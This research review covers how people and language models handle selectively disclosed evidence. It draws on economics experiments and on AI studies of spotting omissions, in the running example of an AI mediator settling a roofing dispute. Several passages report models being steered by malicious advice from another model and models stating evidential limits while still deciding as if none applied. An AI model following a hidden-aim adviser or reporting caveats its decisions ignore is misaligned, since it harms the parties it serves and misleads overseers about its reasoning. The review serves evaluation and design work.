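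Higher stakes did not help receivers either. In an extra round with payoffs ten times as large, they lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Statistics about senders' reports also did not help. After the 45 rounds, the players who had switched roles saw how often senders in their session had reported each number. Among those who had received no earlier feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw these figures and 2.17 in the five rounds after.

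Feedback after every round did make receivers' guesses more accurate. In the first 15 rounds, receivers who got feedback guessed 2.19 after silence, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.90. In the last 15 rounds, they guessed 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. The fixed-role group without feedback was still guessing 2.18 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.59.

Mediators rarely get this kind of feedback. Jin and colleagues contrast cereal, which a buyer can taste, with the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, which a diner seldom learns about. Withheld evidence is more like kitchen cleanliness, because once the contractor and the owner have settled, the mediator is unlikely to learn of the seven other reports.

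The laboratory number game differs greatly from a dispute over a roof, but Jin and colleagues cite similar behavior in real markets. Film studios tend to keep their weaker films from critics until release, and box-office data suggest that audiences don't fully allow for this. Lower-ranked business schools are less likely to display their rankings on their websites. Such cases could have other explanations, but the laboratory results show that readers don't fully allow for missing information even when everyone knows the rules and the sender certainly has the information.

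### Choosing from a larger pool

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders had only one number to report or hide. Farina and colleagues used their urn game, where an A suggests a red urn, to test senders who could choose among several pieces of evidence. Each of 414 students played one of six versions, which varied how many balls the sender could show (up to one or up to three) and how many the sender could choose from (the same number as the limit, 10, or 50). Receivers guessed the probability that the urn was red.

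Senders quickly took advantage of a larger pool of balls. They filled only about two thirds of the available places when they had no spare balls, but at least 95% when they had 10 or 50 to choose from, mostly with their best balls.

Receivers made a little over half of the necessary correction for selected evidence. When a sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which matches Bayes' rule. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they lowered their estimate to 0.64. If all senders showed their best ball, the right estimate would be 0.50, because an A from a pool that large would be almost no evidence about the urn. Receivers who had to interpret silence in Jin and colleagues' game made a similarly incomplete correction.

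Some senders did not behave as the theory predicts, so Farina and colleagues also compared each guess with the best guess given what senders in that version actually did. The table shows how many percentage points receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn by.

| What the receiver saw | Up to one ball shown | Up to three balls shown |
|---|---|---|
| Every ball the sender had | 5.0 | −3.3 |
| Nothing, from a sender with no spare balls | 9.9 | 14.6 |
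| A full set chosen from 10 balls | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| A full set chosen from 50 balls | 10.1 | 11.3 |

Receivers did fairly well when they saw everything. Their errors were broadly similar in size whether senders concealed evidence or selected it. Selection still did more damage because it was much more common. Senders concealed evidence in about a third of rounds when they had no spare balls, but selected it in nearly every round when they had many.

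Farina and colleagues can account for this pattern by assuming that some receivers reason correctly while others ignore what the sender left out and treat the chosen evidence as a random sample. This error is called selection neglect. A mediator who reaches a posterior of 0.89 from the contractor's three passes makes this error.

The students in the urn game received more feedback than any mediator would. After each round, they saw the color of the urn and every ball the sender could have shown, yet these errors come from the last 15 of 30 rounds. The game was shorter than Jin and colleagues', which may partly explain why the errors persisted, but they were also harder to notice. In Jin and colleagues' game, a receiver who guessed 3 and then saw a 1 could tell that the guess was wrong. In the urn game, the urn is red about half the time when the sender shows an A chosen from 50 balls, so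 no single round shows that a guess of 0.64 is too high. Mediators would have the same difficulty, because some contractors who submit three passes do have sound roofs.

### How much information gets through

Farina and colleagues also compared the predicted correlations between the urn's color and the guess with the actual correlations and with those an ideal receiver would have achieved from the same messages.

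| Balls shown, and size of the pool | Theory | Ideal receiver, real senders | Real receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Up to 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Up to 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Up to 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Up to 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Up to 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

As the theory predicted, senders conveyed more when they chose three balls from 10 than when they had only three. But receivers learned hardly any more, and the rise from 0.59 to 0.62 was not statistically significant. A mediator therefore can't count on better document search to make submissions more informative, at least if a person has to interpret them.

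There is better evidence for allowing longer submissions. Raising the limit from one ball to three increased the correlation for real receivers from 0.26 to 0.62 when the pool held 10 balls, but did not improve it when the pool held 50.

### Senders who avoid deceiving

With a pool of 50, senders conveyed far more information than the theory predicted. Much of the difference came from a minority whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red. When the urn was yellow, they held back the misleading As and often showed their worst balls. They made up 9% of senders who chose three balls from 10, and 17% of those who chose three from 50.

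The honest senders gave up only about 34 cents per round with the pool of 10, and 17 cents with the pool of 50, compared with senders who always showed their best evidence. The contractor in the roof case would give up more than $15,000 by filing all ten reports with a mediator that takes evidence at face value. Some contractors would file them all anyway, but it would be unwise to design a procedure that relies on this.

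Deception-averse senders also complicate the case for compulsory disclosure. Farina and colleagues considered a rule requiring senders to show as much evidence as the limit allows. The rule would change little when senders have more evidence than they can show, because they already fill the limit with favorable evidence. Farina and colleagues therefore simulated the rule for the version in which a sender has one ball and can only show it or hide it.

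The simulated correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess was 0.32 without the rule. With the rule, it stayed at 0.32 if receivers responded to each ball as before, and rose to 0.34 if their guesses became correct on average. The latter is plausible because receivers no longer had to interpret silence. The gain was small because the rule had opposing effects. It stopped some senders from hiding a bad ball from a yellow urn, but forced deception-averse senders to show a good ball they would have hidden to avoid misleading the receiver.

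Something similar could happen with a contractor who knows that a roof is defective, though it passed one inspection by luck. An honest contractor might prefer not to file that report, and a rule that compels filing would give the mediator misleading evidence. But this is a weak argument against asking for all ten reports. A sender's private knowledge adds a lot when the only other evidence about an urn is one ball, whereas ten inspections nearly settle whether a roof is sound and leave little for the contractor's discretion to add.

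For readers with limited attention, Farina and colleagues also mention requiring the evidence in a compressed form, as nutrition labels do for food. A form could have a single line for the number of inspections and passes. This contractor's line would read "ten inspections, four passes", which is enough to lower the posterior to 0.02 without the mediator opening a report. The mediator would still need some way to check the figures.

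### Disclosing one thing and hiding another

A contractor might file a good report on the front slope of a roof and say nothing about the back. The contrast should make a reader suspicious, since the contractor evidently knows how to get an inspection and was willing to share one. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) tested whether people do become suspicious in such cases. In their experiment, 120 students played a version of Jin and colleagues' game without feedback. Half played with one secret number and half with two, of which the sender could report both, one or neither.

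Senders with two numbers reported 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% among senders with one number. When asked, they said they expected receivers to be especially suspicious if one number was visible and the other was missing. They predicted that receivers would guess an average of 1.75 for the missing number then, and 1.97 when both were missing.

Receivers were no more suspicious in the game with two numbers, where their average guess for a hidden number was 2.58, than in the game with one, where it was 2.25. When senders revealed just one of their two numbers, they hid the lower one, or one of two equal numbers, 87% of the time. Yet receivers thought there was a substantial chance that the hidden number was the higher of the two. They seem to have treated the decisions to reveal one number and hide the other as unrelated, although the same person had made both.

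The senders disclosed more because they mistakenly expected scepticism, which is mildly encouraging for a mediation platform. A platform that warns parties how its mediator will treat missing reports might get more documents from first-time users, even if the mediator doesn't actually treat missing reports that way. This would work less well on insurers and other frequent users, who can learn from earlier cases how much omissions hurt their outcomes.

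A mediator may also have information that came from neither party, such as the contractor's rating on a review site. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, studied receivers who see a public signal related to the sender's private information. In their experiment, senders disclosed less when the signal was favorable, and receivers who saw no disclosure moved their guesses towards the signal. A contractor with a good rating and a poor inspection report could likewise withhold the report and leave the mediator to rely on the rating.

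The public signal can leave receivers less informed than if they had never seen it. Chen and Jin find that this loss is greatest when the signal is moderately related to the truth. A rating unrelated to roof quality would not change a sensible reader's mind, and one that predicted it almost perfectly would make the inspection report unnecessary. A typical online rating is probably somewhere in between. A mediator that looks up a contractor's reputation should therefore still ask for the inspection reports, and should not treat a good rating as a substitute for them.

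### A person reviewing an AI's draft

These results matter for human review in services such as the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. The experiments used students rather than arbitrators, and none involved an AI draft, so the size of the errors may well differ, and professional training could reduce them. But people failed to correct for missing evidence under conditions close to the reviewer's. The reviewer sees a selected file, usually doesn't learn what was left out, and has to infer it from silence or from the quality of what is there.

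A warning that each party chose its own exhibits is unlikely to be enough. Brenner and colleagues reminded their student readers before every case, and the students still did not fully correct for the missing evidence. Experience without feedback may not help either. Over the study's six disputes, students with partial information became more confident in their predictions, while those who had read both sides became less confident.

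Suppose the form takes three reports, and everyone knows there were ten inspections. An AI that takes the contractor's three passes at face value would draft a payment of $16,000, but the right figure is $9,800. If a reviewer made 60% of the necessary correction, as the receivers in Jin and colleagues' game did, the final payment would be about $12,300. The review would help, but the contractor would still gain about $2,500 by selecting its evidence.

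Two changes to the review seem worth trying. Before showing the draft, the platform could ask the reviewer how strong the other side's case would probably look with all the evidence available. A similar question cut the bias by more than half in Brenner and colleagues' experiment, and asking it takes a minute. The platform could also investigate a sample of closed cases and tell each reviewer what the parties had withheld. Jin and colleagues' results suggest giving this feedback case by case, because a general statistic about how often contractors omit bad reports did not help the receivers in their experiment.

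A reviewer can also correct too much. Suppose the AI has already allowed for selective disclosure and drafts a payment of $9,800, but the draft doesn't mention the adjustment. A conscientious reviewer who sees three passes from ten inspections might apply the same discount again, which would lower the probability that the roof is sound from 0.55 to 0.15 and the payment to about $2,700. For a contractor with a sound roof, that would be worse than no review. The draft should therefore state which documents the AI treated as missing and how much it reduced the payment because of them.

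## Do language models notice and correct for missing evidence?

To do better than taking the contractor's three passes at face value, an AI mediator must notice that the file doesn't show how many inspections there were, and it must give the three reports less weight because the contractor chose them. People tend to make too small an adjustment for this kind of selection. Language models have trouble with both steps, and a model that notices a gap often still decides as if there were none.

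### Spotting a deletion

The simplest way to test whether a model notices missing text is to show it the full text next to the shortened one. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Its score, F1, falls when a model overlooks missing lines or names lines that were still there.

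Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 71%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 70%, both with reasoning switched on. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead of deleting some, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. Deletions were harder to find when there were fewer of them.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs each piece of its input. A model can't attend to a deleted line as it can to an inserted one, because the deleted line is no longer in the text. They tested this by putting a "missing line" marker wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning rose from 67% to 83%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 36% to 52%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker that shows where to look would help any reader.

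An empty slot on a form is the closest thing a mediator has to a marker of missing evidence. If a contractor fills in all three slots on a form, the mediator has no such marker for any facts the contractor left out.

These models date from early 2025, and Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve the task. A current model that can run code would probably compare the two files. But a mediator has only the shortened version, so it can't make that comparison.

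### Omissions in medical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic task. Some doctors use software that drafts a medical note from a recorded consultation, and a second language model, the judge, then checks the note against the transcript. The researchers took clean notes and removed, added or altered one fact. Their main test set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 clean notes.

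Eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT-family model, scored flawed notes and their clean versions. They scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it omitted one. Guessing would give 50%. Asking the judge to check for completeness helped only slightly. Rewording the prompt, combining several votes and using software to optimize the prompt did not produce a usable detector either.

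Changing the task did help. In one method, a model listed the facts in the transcript, and the judge then checked the note for each fact separately. In another, the judge received a single prompt with instructions to carry out the same procedure. The values in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that half of all notes have an omission.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | Chance that a flagged note has an omission |
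|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge with few false alarms | 8.3% | 6.5% | 56% |
| List of facts, then a separate check of each | 24.6% | 2.7% | 90% |
| The same procedure in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 86% |

Asking a model whether a note mentions the patient's allergy gives it a specific fact to look for, which asking whether anything is missing does not. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list and the rest to judging each fact separately. Both methods still missed most omissions. On the same assumption, a note that passed the separate checks would still have a 44% chance of containing an omission, so a mediator should not treat a clean result as proof that a file is complete.

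The ordinary judges had to answer without reasoning first, and a Gemini-family model did better with one of the same prompts, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 4% of clean ones. Newer models may therefore do better than the table suggests. The bigger difference from a dispute is that the judge had a transcript containing everything the note should have included, whereas only the contractor has the other seven reports.

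Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found a similar asymmetry with worked solutions to school maths problems. The largest of four judges, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, rejected 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a required step deleted, and 2.0% of intact ones. This is weaker evidence about disputes than it seems, because the judge had to say whether the answer followed, and a reader can often work out a missing step in arithmetic. In a dispute, a reader told only about three passed inspections can't work out that six others failed.

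### Telling a complete record from a partial one

Suppose someone asks the mediator whether the roof ever failed an inspection, and the file contains three reports, all passes. The answer is no if the building office supplied them as its full log, but unknown if the contractor chose which reports to include. The reports are the same in both cases, so a mediator has to consider where they came from.

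In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction with 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and the same listed facts, but only one record was complete for that question. In half the pairs, the other record was partial. In the rest, it was complete only for something narrower, such as one conference track when the question was about all tracks.

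| Model | Said "no" when the answer was unknown | Said "unknown" when the answer was no | Both examples in a pair right | Both right, with the rule explained and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 43% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 23% | 71% |

All three models too readily treated a record as complete, and explaining the rule helped all three. They still had difficulty recognizing a partial record from the type of source alone. Models that had the rule and reasoned step by step got 95% to 100% of the pairs with a partial record right when the text explicitly described the coverage, but they recognized the partial record only 7% to 22% of the time when they had to infer the coverage from the type of source.

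This strengthens the case for a certificate of completeness. The certificate would also make the file much easier for a model to interpret, because the model could read "these are three of ten inspections" instead of having to consider how contractors choose exhibits.

Some examples mentioned a complete source without showing that the listed facts came from all of it. Even with the rule and reasoning, the models got only 33% to 76% of those pairs right. This suggests that someone could mislead a model by mentioning a complete record while disclosing only part of it. For example, a contractor could truthfully write, "The building office keeps a full log of inspections. We attach three reports." A faithful rewrite would keep both sentences.

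These models are fairly small, and Min and colleagues wrote most of the examples to a template. But the weakness also appeared with real conference proceedings, where Claude Haiku 4.5, given the rule and using step-by-step reasoning, recognized an incomplete list of paper titles as incomplete 28% of the time.

### Deciding without a necessary fact

The study closest to a real dispute, *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), is about unemployment benefits. The researchers worked with Colorado's labor department and wrote 250 questions based on state law and the department's training materials. In 56% of the questions, they left out one or more facts needed for a decision, so the right response was to call the case inconclusive. Every system tested could consult the same legal materials.

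With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM identified only 8% of the incomplete cases, Gemini 3 identified 15%, and GPT-5.2 identified 30%. All four got 84% to 90% of the complete cases right. GPT-5.2 did much better when more facts were missing, identifying 70% of the cases that lacked four.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ruled against the claimant in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Nobody in these cases had chosen to hide anything, though the rulings look a little like sceptical inference. A mediator that behaved this way would penalise a contractor whose report had been lost, and might give no sign that its absence had affected the result.

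*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about people who represent themselves, cites two similar findings on missing facts. One is from a study in which models assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time without saying so. The other is that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer.

Models seem to notice missing information mostly when they have nothing to use in its place. Madiraju gave four small models maths problems that each included an unsupported premise. One problem never gave a price. When the premise was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it had no financial information and could not work out the total. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied and answered $42. Across the experiment, models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to flag the gap when they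 could use the premise in a calculation.

Madiraju acknowledges that using the $3 was a reasonable way to answer the question as asked. But the pattern is worrying for the roof case, because three inspection reports give a mediator plenty to calculate with. A contractor who filed three good reports would probably face fewer questions than one who filed none.

There is also evidence that models can withhold judgment. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), models from three families judged 300 real claims. In one condition, they received only passages written for other claims instead of the relevant evidence. They decided only 7% to 14% of the claims, and some of those decisions may have relied on facts remembered from training. These were openly available models, so declining to decide doesn't require the most advanced systems.

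Two differences probably explain much of the contrast with the benefits study. The fact-checking judges were offered "not enough information" as an answer, while the ordinary prompt in the benefits study asked for a clear determination. Passages about unrelated claims are also easy to recognize as useless. The contractor's reports are relevant, true and consistent with one another, so the fact-checking result gives little reassurance about them.

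Caution also led to fewer correct judgments when the relevant evidence was present. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly, while a larger model from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger model declined far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

### Discounting what a party chose to show

A mediator that recognizes some reports are missing still has to decide how much less weight to give the others. In most research on this, a model reads material that someone else has selected, and researchers measure how much the selection changes the model's decision.

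*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) varied which ordinary documents an AI agent saw. In matched comparisons, changing the mix of documents steered one agent's decisions, but changing only their order did not. A test with five documents predicted how openly available models would respond to a feed of 45 other documents. Current versions of OpenAI's Codex agent were much harder to steer in a sustained way, although a few documents could still shift their decisions.

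Readers who see different evidence should often reach different decisions, so being steered by a selection isn't always a mistake, but it becomes one when the reader has reason to think that an interested party selected the evidence. The five-document test could still help a mediation platform evaluate a model before using it. The platform could give the model several selections of evidence from the same closed case and measure how much its proposals change.

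*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closer to the contractor's situation. In its game, MixTalk, one model knows several facts about a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car. It writes a message to another model and can state, exaggerate or leave out each fact. The receiver can check a limited number of the claims, and then estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. The game penalizes a sender caught in a checkable lie.

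Mahmud and colleagues measure the receiver's "pessimism" about omitted facts, or how far its estimates fall below the average it should have expected beforehand. In the roof case, for example, an inspection has a 0.6 chance of being a pass before any evidence is seen. Suppose the contractor holds ten reports and the form takes only three.

| How the mediator reads the three passes | Expected chance that a missing report is a pass | Pessimism per missing report |
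|---|---|---|
| At face value | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Correctly, knowing that the contractor picked its best three | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| As if every missing report were a fail | 0 | 0.60 |

The face-value reader becomes more optimistic about the missing reports after seeing the chosen ones. A high pessimism score isn't necessarily good either, because the third reader is much too harsh.

Mahmud and colleagues ran tournaments between five models and found that strong senders were often poor receivers. In their example of how scepticism can go wrong, an insurance claim leaves out the patient's risk factors. The receiver was pessimistic about the risk factors but also mistook the omission for a sign of severe symptoms, so it assessed the claim too favorably. Receivers did better when given a written playbook drawn from earlier games. A mediation platform should therefore test how well a model reads partisan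 messages rather than assume that a persuasive model will be hard to persuade.

Even the strongest models can have difficulty with motivated speakers. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Avalon, a game in which two of five players secretly work against the rest. Cherry-picking and strategic omission are among the 37 tactics in its data. A small model trained on this data identified deceivers better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that training can help, but identifying a deceiver in a game is different from estimating what a known partisan left out, such as a contractor who everyone already knows wants the money.

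A mediator could also underuse helpful facts that are in the file. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models could find the important evidence in two professionally written stories. The models tended to pick out striking grounds for suspicion and overlook less noticeable facts that cleared someone. Two stories are too few to establish much, but the result is a reason to be careful with prompts that encourage suspicion.

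### Recognizing a problem without acting on it

A model can fail to discount evidence even when it sees what is wrong. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, carry out 24 tasks with advice from another model. The tasks were to find a safe download, choose the best of several online listings or pick a code change that fixed a security problem. The models succeeded about 71% of the time on their own, about 91% with helpful advice and about 31% with malicious advice.

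When asked, the models could tell malicious advice from good advice. They rated the value of following the advice on a scale from −1 to 1, and every model's average rating of malicious advice was below zero. Robinson and colleagues then added a program that used such ratings to keep a running estimate of how useful the adviser was. The program helped models given malicious advice return to roughly the performance they had without advice, while keeping most of the benefit of good advice.

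Their malicious adviser could lie and had a hidden aim, whereas a contractor submitting genuine reports can't lie about the results and has an obvious aim. Both differences should make a mediator's job easier. But a model can't rate a report that nobody has filed the way it can rate bad advice it has read.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found that fact-checking shows the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Model judges read evidence for and against a claim and could answer that it was supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. On 150 claims whose official label was "conflicting", four recent models chose one side 21% to 48% of the time (29% for GPT-5.6 Terra), even when the prompt described that label in detail and gave three examples. When the prompt described the labels neutrally, the rates were 59% to 64%.

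Xu also asked the judges, in a fresh session, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them identified the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. Having a judge break the claim into parts before giving its verdict corrected only about half of the one-sided answers. For the strongest judge, much of the improvement came from wrongly labeling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

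Nothing was missing from these files, so the experiment doesn't test omission. Picking a side can also be right when the evidence is mixed. For example, four passes and six fails conflict, but they make a sound roof very unlikely. The result is more relevant to what a mediator does after it identifies a weakness in the evidence. It might write in a draft that "the contractor may hold other reports" and still propose $16,000.

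*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) describes cases in which a model noted a limit of the evidence but relied on it anyway. The researchers gave a model a short passage before a decision, then read 48 of its written chains of reasoning. All 48 used the passage to support the recommendation, and 25 did so after stating a limit of the evidence, such as that it showed only a correlation. One model made that point about a passage on proofreading, then used the passage to recommend publishing after a single proofread. The researchers chose these cases for inspection, so the proportion may not be typical.

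A platform should therefore judge a mediator by its proposals, not its caveats. If adding "there were seven other inspections" to a file makes the model write caveats but still propose $16,000, the model has noticed the omission without correcting for it.

### How estimates move as facts arrive

Even a correct list of missing items is of limited use to a mediator that handles the evidence it does have badly. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven openly available models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, evidence one piece at a time. In the simplest task, a model saw up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one. If all biases are equally likely at first and the coin has landed heads h times in t flips, the correct probability of heads is

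(h + 1)/(t + 2)

After three heads in three flips, for example, it is 4/5. The models usually moved in the right direction, but small ones often moved too little and large ones often moved too far, to near certainty. A mediator that overreacted in this way might go above 0.89 after three passes, even before considering that the contractor had picked those passes. The models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so leading models may no longer have this problem.

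The models read accounts of social conflicts, each told by one of the people involved, and predicted whether a forum would blame that person. They also became more favorable to the person when they talked with them as the story unfolded than when they only read the same evidence. An AI mediator that talks privately with the contractor could become more favorable to the contractor in the same way. The platform could have one model collect the facts and another, which had talked to neither side, propose the payment.

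### A sceptical instruction or a checklist

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the mediator's prompt, such as "Each party chose its own evidence, so treat gaps with suspicion." A checklist takes more work, because someone has to list the documents and facts that a complete file would contain. The mediator then looks for each one.

Simple instructions have had mixed results. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits* reports that plain warnings about how the evidence was selected did not solve the problem. Robinson and colleagues found that telling an agent about its adviser's intentions can help. When Min and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to answer "unknown" if in doubt, its unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but its unjustified "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%. Madiraju told a very small model to first label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject, and its accuracy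 on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%.

Afane and colleagues offer the most useful comparison because they tested both an instruction and a checklist on the same cases. The instruction told models to call a case inconclusive if critical facts were missing, and to name those facts. In the checklist system, SPEC, one model call extracted the legal requirements from the official guides, a second compared each requirement with the facts, and a third reviewed the result and chose whether to decide the case or ask for more information.

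| Set-up | Complete cases decided correctly | Incomplete cases recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to watch for gaps | 90% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, told to watch for gaps | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC checklist, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

The instruction made GPT-5.2 good at recognizing gaps but much worse at deciding cases that had none. On these figures, GPT-5.2 makes fewer mistakes with the instruction only if more than about 22% of files lack a necessary fact. Compared with the instruction, the checklist doubled the share of incomplete cases that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized and made it barely worse at deciding complete ones.

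Separating the steps seems to help. When Afane and colleagues combined all three in one call, the system recognized 75% of incomplete cases, down from 89% when the steps were separate. In the medical notes, too, judging each fact separately accounted for most of the improvement. A checklist that a model only reads before writing its proposal would probably help less.

Neither version of the benefits system was sceptical in the economists' sense. Both had instructions not to assume unstated facts, and SPEC also had a rule against assuming that missing information favored either side. That approach is right when a claimant has forgotten to mention something, but it would be too generous to a contractor who refused a clear request for seven named reports without giving a reason.

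A checklist also needs a source. Fox and colleagues had the transcript of the consultation, and Afane and colleagues had a state agency's guides. A roofing platform could start with its closed cases, the contract and the permit rules, then add anything the submissions refer to, such as an email that mentions a second inspector. But its wording matters. The contractor's three passes would satisfy an item that said "independent inspection report". A better checklist would include:

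- a list of every inspection, with its date, inspector and result
- the report of each listed inspection, or an explanation of why it is missing
- the building office's log, if there is one
- photographs of the timbers from before the tiles covered them

Given a list of the ten inspections, ordinary software can count the uploaded reports and find that seven are missing, without relying on a language model to notice.

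The mediator still has to correct for missing reports. A general instruction to be suspicious is too vague, because the right correction depends on why the reports are missing. A prompt that said only "assume the worst" could lead the model to count missing reports as fails even when the form had no room for them. It would be better to first use the checklist to find out which reports exist, then apply a specific rule to any that a party declines to supply.

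### An experiment for mediators

None of these studies gave an AI mediator a one-sided file and measured the settlement it proposed. Nor did any repeat the urn game with a language model as the reader. In that game, the reader knows how many items the other side holds and how many it may show. MixTalk comes closest, but its receivers also had to deal with exaggeration, lies and limits on how much they could check. Most of the research on noticing omissions used small models or models from 2025, so it is uncertain how well the best models of late 2026 notice them.

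The roof case would make a simple test. Every version of the file would contain the same three passes, and the versions would differ only in how they described what the contractor held and could submit.

| What the file states | Correct posterior | Correct payment |
|---|---|---|
| There were three inspections, and the contractor filed all three reports | 0.89 | $16,000 |
| There were either three inspections or ten, with equal probability, and the form takes three reports | 0.63 | $11,300 |
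| There were ten inspections, and the form takes three reports | 0.55 | $9,800 |
| There were ten inspections, the form takes ten reports, and the contractor refused to explain the gap | 0.004 | $66 |

A model that proposed $16,000 every time would be failing to account for selective disclosure, and one that always proposed a low figure would be unfair to the honest contractor in the first row. The researchers could test each version with an ordinary prompt, a sceptical instruction and a checklist.

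They should also present each version both as an explicit probability problem and as an ordinary bundle of statements and exhibits. A leading model would very likely solve the explicit problem, since the calculation takes only a few lines. If it then proposed $16,000 for the same facts in an ordinary file, better mathematical ability would not fix the mediator. The platform itself would have to give the model the number of inspections and the rule for missing ones.
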